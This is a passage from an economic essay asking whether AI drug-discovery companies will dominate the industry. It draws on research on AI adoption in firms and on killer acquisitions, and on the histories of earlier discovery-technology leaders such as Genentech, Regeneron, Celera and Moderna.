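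Most of the gain came from employees who combined AI skills with knowledge of drug discovery. Employees with only AI skills added little. This favours companies that already have many drug hunters, and it may explain why Anthropic paid $400 million for fewer than ten people. The study is observational, so companies that hired AI specialists may have been better run in other ways. Its data also predate today's models. An AI agent that knew as much biology as a good drug hunter could make this combination of skills much less scarce.

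Matteo Tranchero's *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* studies a different kind of prediction. Genome-wide association studies, a major source of the genetic support that Minikel and colleagues examined, flag genes that might be involved in a disease. The results are usually public, so every company gets the same leads, many of them false. Tranchero finds that companies with their own knowledge of the biology use the leads more effectively because they are better at recognising the false ones. Companies can therefore get unequal results from the same prediction, but the advantage goes to those who can judge it, who may not be the ones who made it.

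Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2's predictions. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures than comparable scientists who did not. That figure measures research output, though, and early adopters may be more productive anyway. DeepMind's main commercial reward came later and indirectly, through Isomorphic.

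Some evidence from the wider economy favours concentration. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), found that US firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster between 2010 and 2018 had about 20% more sales growth. Larger firms gained most. These firms were investing in AI to improve their own products, so the result applies more to a large drug company that uses AI well than to a lab that sells AI. It also comes from the period before cheap AI, in which AI was associated with rising concentration, according to Firooz and colleagues.

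These studies mostly find that AI benefits firms that already know a lot about the problem. None of them finds that the owner of the best model captures most of the gain.

### Buying the challengers

A drug company that fears an AI-native rival can also buy it or license its best drug. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied companies buying competing projects to shut them down. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They classed an acquired project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it was for the same disease and worked by the same mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs.

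Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects than the others. The difference was largest when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patents, which is when a new rival would cost it most. An estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were killer acquisitions.

A buyer might also drop an overlapping project for an innocent reason, such as its own drug turning out to be better. That would not explain why, as they also found, these deals are unusually common just below the size at which US companies must notify the antitrust authorities.

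Fewer than one in ten acquisitions were of this kind, so an acquired drug usually has a fair chance of reaching patients under its new owner. Whether or not the new owner develops the drug, the AI company is paid once and stops being a challenger. The price depends on how many others want to buy. Davis (2026), in *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups*, expects large AI companies to become new buyers, investors and customers for independent biotechs, which should raise prices and leave more of the profit with the sellers.

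Lilly's deal with Insilico has some of the features that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It reportedly includes an oral drug that acts on the GLP-1 receptor (pharmaphorum, *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance*), and Lilly already sells the leading medicine of that kind. There is no sign that Lilly means to shelve the pill, and it has good reason to want more obesity drugs. But a promising obesity drug from one of the most advanced AI-native biotechs will now either strengthen the market leader or be dropped, instead of competing with Lilly under Insilico's name.

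Insilico has an expensive Phase 3 trial to run, so $115 million in cash was hard to refuse. Isomorphic and Anthropic have much more money and can turn down such offers. Incumbents will find it harder to use contracts or acquisitions to avoid competing with them than with earlier AI companies.

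## Earlier discovery technologies and the firms that led them

Since 1975, at least five new technologies have changed how companies look for drugs. Of the nine companies that led them early on, only Genentech and Regeneron grew into large businesses with many drugs. None dominated the industry, and five, including Genentech, became part of larger companies.

The nine companies are those that investors and rivals saw at the start as leaders in each major discovery technology of the period. This rule avoids picking famous failures, which would make any lead in technology look worthless, but it still involves judgement. Including structure-based design, in which chemists shape a molecule to fit a protein's measured structure, would add Vertex, which has dominated the treatment of cystic fibrosis for over a decade. Vertex would count as a third success, though its 2024 revenue of $11.0 billion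 was only about 0.7% of the world drug market.

### Genentech and recombinant DNA

Genentech started in 1976 to exploit recombinant DNA, a way of putting a human gene into bacteria so they make the human protein. It produced human insulin in 1978, but it could not keep rivals out for long because Stanford licensed the basic gene-splicing patents to any company that paid a modest fee. By early 1980, Biogen had made interferon in bacteria. A table of gene-engineered drugs in Arcanum's *A génmanipulációval készült első termék, 1985*, from a Hungarian almanac, lists approved interferons from both companies and a Phase 3 vaccine from a third, Chiron.

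Larger partners sold most of these drugs. Eli Lilly was already the biggest US maker of pig insulin and had relationships with doctors and a distribution network. According to Kleiner Perkins' *Genentech*, an early investor's account, Genentech did not want to pay for its own sales force, so Lilly sold the new insulin too.

Growth hormone for children was a smaller market, and Genentech kept most of it. When the FDA approved the drug, Genentech (1985) announced that it would be the first biotechnology company to market a recombinant medicine it had developed itself. Lilly then launched a version that, unlike Genentech's, was identical to the natural hormone. Genentech still had 75% of the market at the end of 1991, six years after approval, according to *Genentech, Inc*, a company history.

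Roche bought 60% of Genentech for $2.1 billion in 1990. Strickland reports in BioWorld that Genentech spent $471 million on research in 1997. That was 46% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about $1 billion. By 2007, revenue had reached $11.7 billion, and Genentech's *2007 Annual Report* says the company had led US cancer drug sales since early 2006.

Genentech is the best historical evidence for the winner-takes-all claim. It turned an early lead into products, used the money for research, and became a leader in a different and much larger field. But most of its growth came from cancer antibodies, about 20 years after rivals had learned to splice genes. It also had a rich owner, Roche. Genentech's *Not Business as Usual* says some of the company's medicines would not have got past early setbacks without Roche's money, though Roche owned Genentech when it published this.

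Genentech also depended on other companies' discoveries. Its cancer drug Rituxan came from IDEC, which became its partner in 1995, two years before the drug was approved. More than half of the company's products and drugs in development came from collaborations, according to Genentech's *Timeless Partnerships*.

Roche bought the rest of Genentech in 2009 for $46.8 billion. Roche and Genentech (2009) expected the combined business to be the seventh-largest drug company in the US by market share.

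### Affymax and combinatorial chemistry

Combinatorial chemistry produces large numbers of molecules by joining chemical building blocks in every possible combination. Joining 100 blocks to 100 others, for example, gives 10,000 molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots then test these molecules against a target. These technologies hugely increased the number of molecules made and tested, but Scannell and Bosley found that the increase had not produced more drugs.

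Affymax, founded in 1988, was one of the leaders. It developed its methods with money from several drug companies, but its managers came to doubt that this arrangement could last. Gordon Ringold, who helped run the company, explains in Stanford eCorner's *Biotech* (2003) that Affymax decided to use its technology to make drugs because a leading technology has a short life. It lacked the infrastructure to do so, so it looked for a buyer that had it.

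Glaxo paid $533 million for Affymax in 1995, according to domain-b's *GlaxoSmithKline to sell-off Affymax* (2001). Other large companies adopted the same methods, and many closed programmes that had searched plants and microbes for medicines, as *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* recounts. By 2001 Glaxo, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), no longer needed Affymax and sold it, but kept using both technologies in its own laboratories, according to Drug Discovery Online's *GlaxoSmithKline divests Affymax business* (2001).

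Huggett reports in BioWorld that venture investors invested $51 million for a majority of Affymax, which means the whole company was worth at most about $102 million, less than a fifth of what Glaxo had paid. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1995 price included a valuable stake in a gene-chip company. The new Affymax won approval for an anaemia drug in 2012 but withdrew it a year later after several patients died of allergic reactions, and the business collapsed.

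### Selling the human genome

The genomics companies of the 1990s had a plausible plan to find the targets for the next generation of drugs by reading human genes before anyone else. Human Genome Sciences began in 1992, and the next year SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay $125 million for a stake in the company and exclusive use of its gene data. Merck responded by paying Washington University to build a similar database and make it public. From 1995, much of what SmithKline had paid for was free to other companies.

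Celera started in 1998 with a faster way to sequence the whole human genome, but it had little time to profit from it. The company planned to sell subscriptions to its results, while a publicly funded project was releasing its own data daily. The two announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera moved into drugs and then diagnostic tests, and Quest Diagnostics bought it in 2011.

Celera had the technology and one extremely valuable molecule, but failed to see what the molecule was worth. In 2006 it sold several early compounds to a small company, Pharmacyclics, for $2 million in cash plus shares and possible later payments. One of them became the blood-cancer drug Imbruvica, and AbbVie bought Pharmacyclics for $21 billion in 2015.

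Human Genome Sciences found a protein in its database that helps certain immune cells survive. An antibody against that protein became Benlysta, which the FDA approved for lupus in 2011. By then the company was 19 years old, and several of its other drugs had failed. GSK, its partner on Benlysta, bought the company in 2012 for about $3.6 billion.

Millennium, founded in 1993, was the most commercially successful of the three. It sold its gene research to several large drug companies at once, including Bayer in a deal worth up to $465 million. It used the proceeds and its highly valued shares to buy other companies. One of these, LeukoSite, brought it the cancer drug Velcade and the antibody that became Entyvio. Takeda bought Millennium in 2008 for $8.8 billion and still depends heavily on Entyvio. Millennium's lead in genomics helped pay for both drugs, which other companies had found by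 other means.

### Antibodies: a toll, a mouse and a partner

In 1975, researchers learned to make unlimited amounts of a single antibody. Those antibodies came from mice, and patients' immune systems often attacked them, so companies competed to make human ones.

Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre held the Cabilly patents, named after the scientist Shmuel Cabilly, on a basic way of producing antibodies in engineered cells. They applied in 1983, but a dispute delayed the main US patent until 2001. Under the rules then in force, it lasted 17 years from grant, so it expired in December 2018. The European version had expired in 2004. More than 70 companies took licences, according to Fish & Richardson's *The Last Cabilly Challenge Quietly Settles*. Genentech was still suing for unpaid royalties in 2023, including on Entyvio (Pearce IP's *Genentech sues Biogen & Millennium for breach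 of Cabilly licence* (2023)).

An AI lab could hardly hope for better control of a tool than this. The patents brought in about $800 million in 2016, of which Roche kept about $500 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Roche nears an earnings cliff as landmark patents come to an end* (2017). But that $800 million, paid by the whole industry, equalled 5% of one customer's $16 billion in annual sales of Humira, just one of the drugs that relied on the patents.

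In 1997 Medarex acquired mice carrying human antibody genes. A rival, Abgenix, had similar mice, so drug companies could choose between two suppliers. Johnson & Johnson used Medarex's mice to make Stelara, which later had sales of more than $10 billion a year. Medarex also developed two cancer antibodies, Yervoy and Opdivo, but Bristol Myers Squibb bought the company for $2.4 billion in 2009, before either was approved. In 2024 Opdivo alone had sales of about $9 billion.

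Regeneron, founded in 1988, had similar technology but a very different result. For its first 20 years it had no approved drug, and its early candidates for nerve disease and obesity failed. In the 2000s it developed mice that made human antibodies and had healthier immune systems than earlier mice of this kind. In 2007 Sanofi agreed to pay up to $100 million a year for antibody research, and later raised this to $160 million. The partnership's biggest success is Dupixent, for eczema and asthma, with sales of about $14 billion in 2024. Sanofi records the sales, but Regeneron gets half the US profits.

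Regeneron could afford to keep such a large share partly because it had another product, the eye drug Eylea. The FDA approved Eylea in 2011, and Regeneron sold it in the US itself. The drug came from an older Regeneron technology, not from the mice. The company has also sequenced the genes of millions of volunteers to help choose targets. Its 2024 revenue was $14.2 billion, less than 1% of the world market.

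Medarex and Regeneron both had excellent mice for producing human antibodies. Regeneron also had a partner that paid for years of research without taking the rights to all the resulting drugs, and Regeneron stayed independent long enough to benefit from that arrangement.

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions a cell uses to make a protein. A vaccine can use it to make the body produce a harmless piece of a virus. CureVac started working on mRNA medicines in 2000, BioNTech in 2008 and Moderna in 2010. Two University of Pennsylvania scientists made a key advance in 2005, when they showed that a chemical change to the RNA stops it from provoking inflammation. BioNTech and Moderna both licensed the technique.

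The US authorised the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna a week apart in December 2020. CureVac had started working on mRNA before BioNTech and Moderna, but it used unmodified RNA, and its vaccine failed in 2021. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna kept most of the market for mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, although China authorised one from the Chinese company CSPC in March 2023.

Pfizer ran the main trial of BioNTech's vaccine and sold it in most countries, while Moderna built its own sales organisation. Neither arrangement produced lasting growth. Between 2022 and 2024, Moderna's revenue fell from $19.3 billion to $3.2 billion, and BioNTech's from €17.3 billion to €2.8 billion. The pandemic was ending, so these declines are not a fair test of the technology. Both companies came away with billions for further research, and BioNTech has put much of its money into a cancer antibody it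 got by buying a Chinese biotech.

The table brings the nine together. The years of scarcity are rough judgements about when a rival, or the public, had something comparable.

| Leader and founding year | Early advantage | Years it stayed scarce | Main sellers of the drugs | Position 10 to 20 years after founding | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech, 1976 | Human proteins from bacteria | 2 | Lilly, Roche, Genentech | Roche owned most of it | $11.7 billion revenue in 2007 |
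| Medarex, 1987 | Mice with human antibody genes | 10, shared with Abgenix | Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb | Independent, no approved drug of its own | Sold in 2009 |
| Affymax, 1988 | Large libraries of molecules | 5 | None for long | Small company after sale by GSK | Collapsed in 2013 |
| Regeneron, 1988 | Better antibody mice | 8 | Sanofi, Bayer, Regeneron | First approval, in year 20 | $14.2 billion revenue in 2024 |
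| Human Genome Sciences, 1992 | Private gene database | 2 | GSK | One important drug | Sold in 2012 |
| Millennium, 1993 | Finding targets from genes | 7 at most | Takeda, Johnson & Johnson | Sold in 2008 | Part of Takeda |
| Celera, 1998 | Fast genome sequencing | Under 2 | AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson | Sold in 2011 | Part of Quest |
| BioNTech, 2008 | Messenger RNA vaccines | 2, shared with Moderna | Pfizer, BioNTech | €2.8 billion revenue in 2024 | Too early |
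| Moderna, 2010 | Messenger RNA vaccines | 2, shared with BioNTech | Moderna | $3.2 billion revenue in 2024 | Too early |

Genentech and Regeneron both did far better in their fourth decade than in their second. An investor who judged them after 20 years would have badly underestimated them, and could make the same mistake with an AI company today. But by the time they became large, their original technologies were no longer scarce. They lasted because they owned drugs, or shares of drugs, and had a large partner's money and sales force. These are the complementary assets that an inventor needs, according to Teece's theory.

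### Eroom's law

These technologies made parts of drug discovery much cheaper, but Jack Scannell and three colleagues pointed out in 2012 that drugs had become more expensive to discover. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The number of new drugs per research dollar halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall that Scannell and Bosley later tried to explain.

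They proposed four causes. A new drug has to improve on old ones that are now cheap generics, regulators have accepted less risk since the thalidomide disaster, companies used to respond to problems by spending more, and researchers expected too much of molecular biology and mass screening. The first cause may matter most. Scannell wrote in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that generics rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%. The spread of generics pushed companies towards diseases with poor laboratory tests, such as Alzheimer's.

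The decline in new drugs per billion dollars of research spending stopped around 2010. Annual approvals, long between 20 and 30, roughly doubled, but research spending rose too, so the ratio has since "bumped around flat", as Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The average new drug now suits fewer patients because more new drugs treat rare diseases.

Scannell partly credits genetics for the improvement, because it can link a rare disease to its cause and so give researchers a better test. Genomics therefore helped, but mostly a decade after its early leaders' shares had peaked, when anyone could use the data.

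Eroom's law shows that making discovery steps cheaper was not enough to produce more drugs per dollar, though output might have fallen further without the new tools. Scannell also doubts that the makers of such tools get most of the gains. He and two economists modelled markets for drug research and found that, under some assumptions, the value goes to the few large companies downstream. He cites an old joke among investors that every platform company becomes a product company. Affymax and all three genomics companies tried to make that change.

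### How far the comparison holds for AI

Five technologies are a small sample. If each had a 45% chance of producing a dominant company, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none would produce one. If each had a 13% chance, the odds of that would be about even. The record is a reason to start sceptical of the winner-takes-all claim, but it can't rule the claim out.

Combinatorial chemistry made molecules and genomics suggested targets, so each left the other steps as slow as before. AI can help with both, and perhaps with trials. Scannell thinks the best results will come from combining realistic biological tests with the volume that AI makes possible, and says some companies are already doing this. But he points out that computers have helped design drugs for decades, during much of the decline. Mark Gerstein of Yale, quoted in *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, says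 AI has so far been less successful at discovering drugs than researchers had hoped.

That could change once companies reorganise around AI. Scannell borrows an analogy from David Shaywitz about American factories, which at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity jumped only 20 or 30 years later, after owners rebuilt their factories to power each workstation separately. Today's trial results may therefore understate what AI will do for medicine. They would also be a poor guide to who will profit. With electricity, though, every factory owner could buy power, and the power companies did not end up owning the factories.

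Money is another difference. Genentech raised $35 million when it first sold shares in 1980, about $140 million in today's prices, and had to give partners the rights to most of its early drugs. Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion over three funding rounds, about 55 times as much as Genentech's share sale after adjusting for inflation, and can keep the rights to more of what it finds. But money was not enough for Celera, which raised nearly $1 billion in 2000.

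The most important difference is that AI can help improve itself. AI labs already use their models to write most of their code, whereas recombinant DNA did not make Genentech much better at inventing the next version of recombinant DNA. In the nine cases, rivals had something comparable within about ten years at most, and often within two. Leaders that brought a drug of their own to market took between nine and 24 years from their founding to launch the first one. A company whose AI kept improving faster than its rivals' and also shortened trials could get its first drug to market before they caught up.
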